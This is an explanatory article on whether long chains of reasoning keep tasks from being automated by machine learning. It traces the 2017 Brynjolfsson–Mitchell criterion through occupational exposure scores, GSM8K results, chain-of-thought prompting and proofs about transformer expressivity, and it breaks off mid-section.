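# Which tasks resist automation by machine learning because they need long chains of reasoning

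## The 2017 claim that long reasoning chains limit machine learning

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs that improve at a task from examples or experience instead of following hand-written rules. In December 2017 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published *What Can Machine Learning Do? Workforce Implications* in the journal *Science*. The article lists eight criteria for tasks that suit ML. The fourth is that the task needs no long chain of reasoning that depends on background knowledge or common sense. In a reasoning chain, each step uses the results of earlier ones. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since done many of the tasks that this criterion ruled out. It is less clear whether the length of the reasoning made those tasks hard, because long reasoning usually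 comes with other difficulties, such as missing knowledge or slow feedback.

### Machine learning in 2017

Most of the successes of that time came from supervised learning. A programmer collects pairs of an input and the correct output, such as a photograph and a label for what it shows, and a training algorithm adjusts the program until it gives the right outputs. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, Andrew Ng (2016), who then led a team at the Chinese internet company Baidu, summarised this for executives as "A→B", meaning that some input data A quickly yields a simple response B. He wrote that a program that tags photographs needed tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and that a speech recogniser needed tens of thousands of hours of audio with transcripts.

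The program between A and B was usually a deep neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training gradually changes these strengths so that each input tends to produce its label. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), a critic of the technique, described it in *Deep Learning* much as Ng did, as a way to learn a mapping from inputs to outputs that works well when data are plentiful and new cases resemble old ones.

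Economists took an interest in this kind of program because it could do things that earlier software could not. *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018) explains the difference with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we "know more than we can tell". People recognise a face without being able to list the rules they use, so no programmer could write those rules down, but a network infers them from examples.

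Brynjolfsson and Mitchell took from labour economics the view that an occupation is a bundle of tasks, some of which suit a given technology better than others. Their eight criteria therefore apply to single tasks, not whole jobs. Mitchell's example was dermatology. Researchers had shown in 2017 that a program trained on more than 130,000 labelled examples of skin lesions could detect skin cancers better than a dermatologist. *Machine Learning Will Change Jobs* (Spice 2017), Carnegie Mellon University's notice of the *Science* article, reports that Mitchell still expected dermatologists to stay and have more time for their patients. Brynjolfsson and colleagues later scored thousands of work activities with an extended version of the criteria.

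### The wording of the fourth criterion

The fourth of the eight criteria excludes tasks that need "long chains of logic or reasoning" when these depend on "diverse background knowledge or common sense". Under the other seven, a suitable task has well-defined inputs and outputs, large digital data sets of input-output pairs, and clear feedback on clearly definable goals. It also needs no detailed explanation of the decision, tolerates some error, involves a phenomenon that does not change quickly, and requires no special dexterity, physical skill or mobility.

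Brynjolfsson and Mitchell started from the fact that supervised learning is good at finding associations in data. It does well at video games that call for quick reactions and give instant feedback. It does worse at games in which the best action depends on an event far back in time, because the program has to remember that event. The program may also lack knowledge of the world that every human player has, such as where in a room a newly introduced item is likely to be. People can guess this from having lived in houses, but a program that has received only a game's pixels has no basis for a guess. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell did not use the argument, later common in debates about language models, that a small chance of error at each step adds up over many steps.

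Read strictly, the criterion covers only tasks that need both a long chain of reasoning and outside knowledge. Readers missed this detail early on. In Carnegie Mellon's notice, Spice listed long chains of reasoning, diverse background knowledge and common sense as alternatives, any one of which makes a task a poor fit. The strict reading fits the technology of the time better. Ordinary software had handled long chains for decades when someone could write down the rules. A payroll program, for example, carries out very many dependent steps. ML could handle knowledge that nobody can write down if one quick judgement was enough. Neither could handle a task that needed many steps, with unwritten knowledge at several of them.

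Common sense is hard to define. The *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) divides it into a general understanding of how the physical world works, a basic understanding of human motives, and the common facts that an average adult knows. People seldom state this knowledge because they assume everyone else has it, which made it difficult to put into a machine.

### Ng's one-second rule

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell supported their fourth criterion with a rule of thumb from Ng's 2016 article. Ng wrote that AI can probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that most people can do with "less than one second of thought". His examples were examining security video for suspicious behaviour, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online. Thinking time is a rough measure of the length of a reasoning chain, since a second is long enough to recognise something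 but leaves little time to reason in steps.

The rule covers only tasks that take less than a second, so it does not imply that a task which takes an hour is safe from automation. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell needed something like the converse, that longer tasks resist automation, and they had to make exceptions for chess and Go.

Marcus objected to the rule as Ng had stated it, arguing that machines could not do many things ordinary people do in a second, such as understand a sentence. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had collected questions that anyone can answer at once, such as whether a polyester shirt can go into a salad, or whether a pin pushed into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as Marcus knew, nobody had tried to answer such questions with deep learning. They take about one step of reasoning, so their difficulty for machines in 2018 came entirely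 from missing knowledge.

In the late 1990s, Marcus trained small neural networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers as examples. The networks then handled other even numbers but failed on odd ones, and gave 14 for 15. Again the task takes a single step, and the networks failed because the test numbers differed from the training examples. Robin Jia and Percy Liang found similar evidence in reading comprehension. When they added a misleading sentence to passages that sixteen trained programs had to answer questions about, mean accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. These results are about the networks of their day, and current language models answer the carrot question easily. But the results do show that an ML system could fail at a task for reasons unrelated to the length of its reasoning, and a test with long chains would not have shown whether length or something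 else caused the failure.

### The exception for Go and chess

Go and chess require long sequences of moves in which each move depends on earlier ones. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell treated them as exceptions because a computer can simulate these games quickly and with perfect accuracy. A program can play against itself millions of times to collect correctly labeled training examples. They wrote that most real-world domains have no perfect simulation.

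AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, appeared in the same month as their article and is a good illustration of the self-labelling. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game and almost nothing else. Its neural network, with adjustable parameters θ, takes in a position and puts out a probability for each possible move, **p**, together with an estimate *v* of the final result. Before each move in training, a search procedure runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network, and turns them into an improved set of move probabilities, **π**. When the game is over, the rules give a score *z* of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Each position in the game now has two labels, **π** and *z*, and no human has supplied either. Training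 adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The middle term penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the last term, weighted by a constant *c*, penalises large parameters.

AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess in nine hours and 21 million games of Go in 34 hours. It then played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and lost none. One of the wins that Silver and colleagues published lasted 117 moves, so the reasoning chains were long.

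AlphaZero's network, however, evaluates a position without looking ahead, which is close to the kind of task Ng had in mind. A search algorithm that people designed does the looking ahead, and it works because the exact rules allow it to compute the position after any sequence of moves. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence that a long chain is no barrier when a program can simulate every step exactly, but weaker evidence that a network could work through such a chain by itself.

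### The tasks they expected to stay hard

The video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores rooms and has to find keys to open doors, was already a clear case. In 2015 Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues described in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* how they trained a program on 49 Atari 2600 games, giving it only the pixels, the score and the available actions. It achieved more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. The researchers wrote that games demanding planning over longer stretches of time remained a major challenge for every existing program, and named *Montezuma's Revenge* as an example. This fits poorly with the exception for Go and chess, because a computer can also run an Atari game quickly and exactly. One difference is that AlphaZero knew the rules and could try out moves before choosing one, whereas the Atari program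 could not.

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell also wrote that ML could help lawyers classify documents that might be relevant to a case, but would have a much harder time interviewing witnesses or developing a winning legal strategy. They did not tie this example to a particular criterion. Legal strategy fits the fourth criterion well, since it involves planning several moves ahead with a great deal of knowledge about judges, opponents and clients. But it also lacks clear and frequent feedback, which is another of their criteria, so a program's failure at it would not by itself show that long reasoning was the obstacle.

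Other tasks they considered hard for ML have little to do with reasoning chains. They thought ML was poorly suited to comforting patients, which is emotionally fraught, and to talking with other doctors, which is unstructured. Mitchell said at the time that jobs built on human contact would become more valuable because machines could not take them over. They listed dexterity as a separate criterion. A robot's failure to fold a shirt or a chatbot's failure to console someone is not evidence for or against the fourth criterion.

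### The systems that came afterwards

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell based their criteria on ML as it was in 2017. They wrote that its successes relied heavily on supervised learning, usually with deep networks, and that other approaches would probably suit other kinds of task. A year later, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also limited their scores to ML "as ML currently exists" and expected that the questions would need updating as the technology advanced. Brynjolfsson was less cautious in testimony to the US Congress in September 2019. Brynjolfsson (2019) said that machines were superhuman at many tasks that map inputs to outputs, but that humans did better at most other tasks and would "almost surely" continue to do so for decades.

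The systems that have since put this forecast in doubt also started from input-output pairs. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. It takes the text so far, produces the next token (a word or a piece of one), adds it to the text and repeats. Text provides its own labels, because the right answer to each prediction is the token that follows, so developers can train on far more material than anyone could label by hand. They can also use much larger networks. *MLCopilot* (2023), a paper on applying LLMs to machine learning problems, gives their typical size as tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, while the image-recognition network that made deep learning famous in 2012 had 60 million. Much of the background knowledge that was "unknown to the computer" in 2017 is somewhere in the training text. Even so, *MLCopilot* described LLMs as quite limited at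 complicated reasoning, among other things.

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before it gives its answer. The model predicts each step from the text so far, including the steps it has already written. It can therefore work through a problem in small steps and use its earlier results, rather than go from question to answer in one step. Some of the best-known early evidence that this helps came from school arithmetic.

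A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Developers train it mostly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs and is easiest to apply where a program can check the final answer. An agent is an LLM that acts over many turns. It uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and reads the results before taking its next action.

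### Telling length apart from other obstacles

When someone considers a task's chain of reasoning too long for machine learning, it helps to ask how long the chain really is, whether anyone can check the steps, whether the program can access the knowledge it needs, and how quickly feedback comes.

The length of a reasoning chain depends on how many steps build on earlier ones, not on the total amount of work. A lawyer who sorts ten thousand documents by relevance makes ten thousand short judgements, and hardly any of them depends on another. Planning the strategy for the same case may take only a few dozen decisions, but an early mistake can spoil all the rest. Someone who can test each step can limit this damage by fixing mistakes before building on them. In chess, the rules show immediately that a move is illegal, but they don't show that a legal move was bad until much later in the game.

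Knowledge can be missing from a task of any length, as the pin and the carrot show. Go is a very long task, but the knowledge is complete because the rules fit on a page and nothing outside them affects who wins. Feedback also varies widely. AlphaZero spent about a fifth of a second on each move in its training games of Go and received the result as soon as each game ended. A lawsuit produces one result, months or years after the decisions that led to it, and the lawyers cannot repeat it to test a different strategy.

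## How researchers rated occupations, and how the ratings changed

In 2018 Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, with the economist Daniel Rock, applied the 2017 criteria to the whole US economy. They used records for 964 occupations and 18,156 tasks from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people in each occupation do. O\*NET links these tasks to 2,069 more general work activities that different occupations share.

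### Turning the criteria into scores

Brynjolfsson and colleagues expanded the criteria into 23 statements about a work activity. Workers on the crowdsourcing website CrowdFlower then rated how much they agreed with each statement, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The activity's suitability for machine learning (SML) score is the average rating across the statements. Each task's score is based on the activities linked to it, and each occupation's score is based on its tasks, with more weight on the tasks that matter most to the job.

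Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2023), in *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, reprinted 21 of the statements. Two come close to the fourth criterion: item 7, "Task does not require complex, abstract reasoning", and item 14, "Long term planning is not required to successfully complete the task". Item 19, "Many components of the task can be completed in a second or less", restates Ng's one-second rule in a form that crowd workers can rate.

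The new wording changed the criterion. None of the 21 statements mentions background knowledge, common sense or the number of steps. Item 7 concerns how abstract the reasoning is, so a difficult three-step argument would score worse on it than a payroll run of many thousand steps. Some long sequences even raised the score, because item 11 favours tasks that rules can describe and item 21 favours tasks whose actions "must be completed in a very specific order".

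### What the scores showed

The average occupation scored 3.47. These were the five lowest and the five highest:

| Lowest | SML | Highest | SML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 2.78 | Concierges | 3.90 |
| Animal scientists | 3.09 | Mechanical drafters | 3.90 |
| Archaeologists | 3.11 | Morticians, undertakers and funeral directors | 3.89 |
| Public address announcers | 3.13 | Credit authorisers | 3.78 |
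| Plasterers and stucco masons | 3.14 | Brokerage clerks | 3.78 |

Long reasoning explains little of this. Massage and plastering are physical work, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted as a challenge for ML. Animal scientists and archaeologists reason at length, but they also do physical work, such as handling animals and digging. Economists, who spend most of their time on abstract reasoning, scored 3.46, almost exactly the average. Their score is weak evidence, though, because nearly every occupation was close to the average, with the middle half scoring between 3.40 and 3.50.

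The way the scores were built explains part of the result. According to Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, all 23 statements had equal weight. Changing the answer to one statement from 5 to 1 therefore lowers a score by

$$\frac{5-1}{23} \approx 0.17,$$

which is a little over half the standard deviation across tasks (0.31). Suppose that a task gets the worst possible rating for abstract reasoning and a 4 on the other 22 statements. Its score is 89/23, or about 3.87, and a score of 3.68 was enough to put a task in the top quarter. So a task could fail the reasoning criterion completely and still rank among the most suitable. Averaging had turned a condition into a small deduction.

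The reasoning statement may have affected the ranking of occupations. Occupation scores vary much less than task scores, with a standard deviation of only 0.11, so deducting 0.17 from every task in a job would move that job far down the list. How often this happened depends on how much the answers to item 7 varied between jobs. In a companion paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also evaluated Boolean combinations of the scores. Such a rule can exclude a task for failing a single statement, which is closer to the wording of the 2017 criterion.

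### Asking whether a language model saves time

Five years later Rock worked on a second measure, this time with researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, dropped the list of task properties and asked one question about each task: would access to an LLM cut the time it takes by at least half, with no loss of quality? They called a task that passes this test "exposed", and they used three labels:

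- E0, no exposure: the LLM saves less than half the time, or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: an LLM in a chat window is enough to halve the time.
- E2, exposure with added software: the LLM alone is not enough, but developers could build software on top of it that would halve the time.

Their main measure for an occupation, β, counts a directly exposed task fully and a task that needs added software half:

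$$\beta = E_1 + 0.5\,E_2$$

Here $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the shares of the occupation's tasks with each label. Human annotators who knew OpenAI's models well produced one set of labels, and GPT-4 produced another. By the human labels, the average occupation had 14% of its tasks directly exposed and a β of 0.30. About 19% of workers were in occupations with a β above 0.5.

This test has no explicit criterion for reasoning, so an annotator who thought that LLMs reason badly would label a task that needs reasoning E0. Eloundou and colleagues compared exposure with O\*NET's ratings of how important various skills are in each occupation. Exposure was clearly lower where science and critical thinking mattered more, and clearly higher where programming and writing did. This is mixed evidence for the idea that long reasoning protects a job, since programming also involves long chains of dependent steps.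 Scientific jobs also differ from programming in other ways, such as laboratory work, and a correlation across occupations cannot separate these causes.

Occupations that need long preparation were among the more exposed. O\*NET sorts occupations into five "Job Zones" by how much education, experience and training they require. The share of workers in occupations with β above one half was zero in the lowest zone, about 11% in the middle one, 34.5% in the fourth and 26.5% in the highest. But SML scores had almost no relation to pay (correlation of −0.14 with wage percentile). Steele and Cruz compared seven measures and found that those published since 2020 all show higher exposure in better-paid and more complex occupations.

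Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's view also changed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, a 2024 US National Academies study that they co-chaired, lists failures to reason correctly from given facts among the remaining faults of LLMs, along with invented answers and bias. This judgement is milder than theirs in 2017, because a tool that sometimes reasons wrongly can still be useful for a task that needs reasoning.

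### The measures of 2026

By 2026 most researchers who built such measures assumed that AI could reason and looked for other obstacles. The clearest case is the index in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, November 2026), for which seven reasoning models labeled 18,796 occupation-task pairs. The researchers kept the halving test and the labels from 2023 (with a separate label, E3, for tasks that depend on images), but they told the models to imagine a much more capable agent that reasons, makes plans with many steps, browses the web and works in ordinary office software. In their instructions, examples of work that such an agent speeds up directly include breaking an ambiguous problem into parts and drawing up a project plan. The obstacles they list for E2 include access to a company's internal databases, compliance rules and "long horizon monitoring", which requires a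 system to keep watch for a long time but may take very little reasoning.

In the main version of the index, each model was also given recent news and research about AI. It split the task into two to five parts and labelled the task according to the part that takes up most of the worker's time. Mouchel and colleagues combined the seven models' labels, giving more weight to models whose labels better matched actual use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Analytical work scored higher than it had in 2023. Paralegals, for example, went from 0.53 to 0.86, and the score for market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89. Scores fell for work that depends on physical presence or live interaction, from 0.96 to 0.21 for court reporters and from 0.48 to 0.05 for general paediatricians. The models were instructed to assume that LLMs can do the reasoning in a job such as a paralegal's, so the scores are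 not evidence that they can.

Steele and Cruz made a similar assumption in their own measure, which starts from 1.9 million queries to Claude in August 2025 and adds data on how people use ChatGPT at work. They included "advanced multi-step logical reasoning" among the abilities of current and near-future systems. They assumed that AI could do 80% of the work in the most frequently queried tasks and 5% in tasks with no recorded queries, which made up 85% of all tasks.

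In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) tried to replace general judgements with a detailed account of each task. An LLM plays a worker who has a chatbot. It lists the steps of the task, estimates how long each step takes now and how much time the chatbot would save on it, and adds up the savings. The researchers ran this three times for each task and took the median. On this measure, 46.6% of occupations have at least half of their tasks at medium or high exposure, meaning that the chatbot would cut the task's time by at least a quarter. When an LLM instead rated the same tasks against a written list of capabilities, the figure was 68.7%.

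Taking restaurant reservations shows where the gap comes from. The rubric rating gave a saving of 80–100%, while the step-by-step account gave 0–25%, partly because updating the waiting list and calling people back requires a chatbot connected to the restaurant's systems. Across all tasks, the most common reason for a small saving was physical work, followed by obstacles such as real-time monitoring, live interaction, privacy and proprietary systems. Wan and colleagues do not report long reasoning among the main obstacles. Their method could in principle have found it, since it breaks each task into steps, but the simulated worker estimates the savings one step at a time, so an error that a chatbot makes early and carries through later steps would be easy to miss.

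### A measure that still finds planning weak

One 2026 measure does give planning a large role. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, tested six AI systems on about 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks. Two LLMs had first rated how much each question demands of various mental capabilities, from 0 (not needed) to 5 (very high). After merging capabilities that tend to occur together, the researchers had eight dimensions. For each one they compared a system's capability with the demand of the question:

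$$m_{jk} = c_k - D_{jk}$$

Here $c_k$ is the system's capability on dimension $k$, on a logarithmic scale, and $D_{jk}$ is the demand of question $j$ on that dimension. A positive margin $m_{jk}$ makes a correct answer more likely. The formula that combines the margins gives extra weight to the lowest ones, so a single weak capability can lead to a wrong answer. The researchers then estimated each $c_k$ from the system's right and wrong answers.

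All six systems had similar strengths and weaknesses. On average, they scored highest on factual knowledge (5.6), social understanding (4.1) and language (4.0). They scored much lower on planning and simulating actions (2.0), instrumental reasoning, which concerns using objects and actions to reach a goal (1.2), and keeping track of objects (0.3). The best system, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 4.25 on planning, and the next best scored 2.37.

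Prunty and colleagues also asked 410 employees which capabilities their work needs most. Planning was among the most important in nearly every activity. To estimate how well a system suits an activity, they take a weighted geometric mean of its capabilities $\theta_k = e^{c_k}$, with the employees' answers as the weights $w_k$:

$$S = \prod_k \theta_k^{\,w_k}$$

A very low value pulls down a geometric mean more than an ordinary average, so a serious weakness in planning lowers a system's score here more than a bad answer on item 14 lowered a task's score in 2018.

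I̶t would still be a mistake to read this as support for the 2017 criterion.

The ratings describe how demanding the planning is, and even a short plan can be demanding. Nearly every question required both planning and factual knowledge, so the systems' raw accuracy was almost the same on questions that need planning (57%) and questions that need knowledge (59%). The large gap in the profiles therefore depends on the statistical model. When Prunty and colleagues tested that model on simulated systems with known capabilities, its estimates of instrumental reasoning were the least accurate. The six systems included small ones such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano, and all six are older than the best models of late 2026.

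### Beliefs and performance

SML and exposure scores record what raters believed about a task at a certain date, so they are good evidence of how expectations changed. In 2018 a need for abstract reasoning lowered a task's score, but by 2026 raters had instructions to assume that AI can reason. The scores are poor evidence of whether a machine can do a task, because nobody tested a machine on it. Prunty and colleagues used test results for the AI systems, but their information about the work itself comes from employees' opinions.

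The ratings are also unstable. In Eloundou and colleagues' study, human annotators and GPT-4 gave the same label, out of three, to only about 66% of tasks. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) found that changing only the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changed more than 20% of the labels. When they gave the models news articles, research abstracts and facts about the workplace to judge from, fewer than 1.6% of the labels changed, though this consistency doesn't show that the labels were correct.

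Different methods can also put the same job at opposite ends of the scale. Brokerage clerks had one of the five highest SML scores, but Septiandri and colleagues, who matched task descriptions with AI patents from 2015 to 2022, ranked them among the 20 least affected occupations. The number of exposed workers depends on how much weight is given to tasks that need added software or image capabilities, which no test of AI can settle. If these tasks count half, the November 2026 index puts 30.1 million US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5, fewer than the 36.2 million under the 2023 labels. If they count for nothing, it puts 8.6 million there, more than the 5.5 million under the 2023 labels.

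Eloundou and colleagues raised a more basic problem with their own method, and it affects how well the ratings capture long reasoning. O\*NET divides a job into separate tasks, and raters judge each task on its own, even though some depend on the results of others. For example, a lawyer's research, drafting and advice to a client may each look easy to speed up, but a mistake in the research spoils the advice. Raters don't score the reasoning that connects these tasks because it isn't part of any one of them.

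## School arithmetic problems and written-out steps

School arithmetic problems test machines more directly than the ratings of occupations do, because a word problem has one correct numerical answer and usually takes several steps that build on one another. Language models did badly at such problems until 2022, and the methods that changed this led to today's reasoning models.

### Problems of two to eight steps

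The standard test is GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It contains about 8,500 problems that people wrote for the test. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them. In one problem, Mrs Lim's cows give 68 gallons of milk one morning, 82 that evening, and 18 fewer the next morning than on the first. She sells all but 24 gallons at $3.50 a gallon. To find her revenue, the solver works out the second morning's milk (68 − 18 = 50), the total (68 + 82 + 50 = 200), the amount sold (200 − 24 = 176) and the revenue (176 × $3.50 = $616).

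Some of the problems also need everyday knowledge, such as the number of days in a week. GSM8K is a mild version of the kind of task Brynjolfsson and Mitchell ruled out for machine learning in 2017, because its problems need only short chains of reasoning and very little background knowledge.

Cobbe and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's model GPT-3 on 7,500 of the problems and their written solutions. A version with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out a solution first, but 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. Larger versions did better, but accuracy rose slowly with size. The researchers roughly extrapolated that a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 has.

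Cobbe and colleagues attributed much of the difficulty to single mistakes, since a model that writes one token at a time had no way to correct an earlier line. People make such mistakes too. In one of the paper's three example problems, the official solution counts three cans of soda too many and ends with 11 left over instead of 14. To reduce the effect of such mistakes, Cobbe and colleagues used a verifier, a second model that scored 100 candidate solutions so that the system could return the best one. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger, and it brought the record on GSM8K to 55%.

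### Chain-of-thought prompting

A few months later, a team at Google found that large models could write useful steps without any training on the problems. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight example questions with answers in front of each new question. In the standard prompt, each example had only its final answer. In the chain-of-thought prompt, a few short sentences of working came first. Here is one example in both versions, in shortened form, with a model's response to a new question:

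| | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Example in the prompt: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many does he have now? | 11 | 2 cans of 3 balls make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |
| New question: a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6. How many does it have? | 27 (wrong) | 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. (correct) |

Wei and colleagues tried both prompts on five families of models. On GSM8K the models solved these percentages of the problems:

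| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Codex | not stated | 19.7 | 63.1 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

With eight examples, the largest PaLM model did slightly better than GPT-3 had done with thousands of training problems and a verifier.

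How much a model gained from writing out steps depended on its size. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often scored slightly lower than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for benefiting at about 100 billion parameters, although writing out steps had already tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM. Much smaller models now benefit too. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested 29 models with at most 35 billion parameters in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. The one-third of these models that benefited most gained 69 percentage points on GSM8K from writing out steps.

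The best evidence that length was the obstacle comes from MAWPS, an older collection of word problems that Wei and colleagues split by type. GPT-3 solved 90.9% of the single-operation problems when it answered immediately and 88.8% when it wrote out its steps. It solved 33.8% of the multi-step problems when it answered immediately and 91.7% when it wrote out its steps. The arithmetic is elementary in both groups, so the number of steps is the most likely reason GPT-3 failed on most multi-step problems without written steps.

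Wei and colleagues also changed the prompt in three ways to find out what it is about the steps that helps. They used LaMDA, whose score on GSM8K had risen from 6.5% to 14.3%:

- When the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, it scored 6.4%. Extra computation with no content did not help.
- When it wrote the steps after the answer, it scored 6.1%. If the steps had only helped the model to recall relevant knowledge, the examples should have had some effect even in this order.
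- When it wrote only an equation before the answer, it scored 5.4%. Equations did help on simpler problems of one or two steps, so the GSM8K questions were probably too hard to turn into an equation in one go.

The equation result suggests that part of the difficulty was understanding the question. The researchers found the same when they read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions. In 46%, the reasoning was right except for a calculation error, a wrong number or a missing step. The other 54% had major errors, nearly all of which involved misunderstanding the problem.

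Models soon turned out not to need the examples. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), adding a request for reasoning to the question leads the model to begin with a phrase such as "Let's break down the problem step by step" and continue in that manner. This improves accuracy significantly, though worked examples did better on the arithmetic tests that compared the two methods.

### Why written steps help a transformer

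Nearly all LLMs are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of layers. To produce one token, the network passes the text through each layer once, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it does at most 96 layers of work in sequence for each token, however hard the question is. A longer question adds parallel work but no layers.

Writing out steps gets around this limit because each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass, which starts again from the bottom layer. A model that writes 100 tokens before its answer makes 100 passes, and each can build on the ones before.

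The standard example is a shell game. Someone puts five cups, A to E, in a row and repeatedly swaps two of them. The task is to give the final order:

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 1 and 2 | E C A D B |
| 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

If a model writes down the order after every swap, each line depends only on the line above it and one swap. The model repeats the same easy step, and a thousand swaps take a thousand lines.

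A model that has to give the final order at once must process all the swaps in a single pass. It could save time by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs in one round of computation, combining those pairs in the next, and so on, so that a thousand swaps would take about ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

Some long sequences have a shortcut. To know whether a coin is still heads up after many people have had the chance to flip it, a network only has to count the flips, which it can do in parallel because their order doesn't matter. Tracking cup swaps is harder because the order does matter. Mathematicians know a more elaborate shortcut for up to four cups that takes a fixed number of rounds, but they believe none exists for five or more.

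### What the theorems state

Computer scientists have made this argument precise by comparing transformers with circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length $n$. The gates may compute AND, OR, NOT or the majority of any number of inputs. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from the earlier result that a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it has a fixed number of layers and stores each number with about $\log n$ bits.

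Now let the model write $t(n)$ tokens before it answers, and let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the set of problems that some transformer can solve in this way. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}\big(t(n)^2 + n^2\big)$$

Here $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ contains the problems that a Turing machine, the usual mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. The tilde means the bound ignores logarithmic factors. If $t(n)$ can be any polynomial, both ends of the formula become P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, so a transformer with polynomially many written steps can solve exactly those problems. With about $n$ steps it can solve the cup problem, but with only about $\log n$ steps it gains little, if anything.

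The left half of the formula depends on some assumptions about the network. Attention, the operation by which a layer collects information from other positions in the text, must spread its weight evenly over the positions it selects and ignore the current position. The network must also use a slightly more general form of the normalisation step found in ordinary transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal credit Feng and colleagues with an earlier result of this kind for a single problem in modular arithmetic.

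Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a version that is closer to real hardware, where each number has a fixed number of bits. Without written steps, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates. With $T$ written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ gates can solve, as long as the vectors inside the network grow with $\log n$. Mathematicians have proved that the five-cup problem lies outside AC⁰. They widely conjecture that it also lies outside TC⁰, and the limit on the more precise transformers depends on that conjecture.

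Later work has not changed these results much. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, and that a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine.

These theorems apply to inputs of growing length, so they do not settle whether a particular model can solve a particular problem. The longest GSM8K problems take eight steps, which is few compared with 96 layers. The theorems do not rule out a large transformer solving such a problem in one pass, so the failures of 2021 and 2022 probably came more from what the models had learned than from a limit of the architecture.

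### Whether training finds the solution

Even when a theorem proves that some transformer can solve a problem, training may not produce that transformer. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied both what transformers can solve and what they learn through training. They trained small transformers on a variant of the cup problem in which each move amounts to an even number of swaps. This leaves 60 possible orders, so a random guess is right one time in 60.

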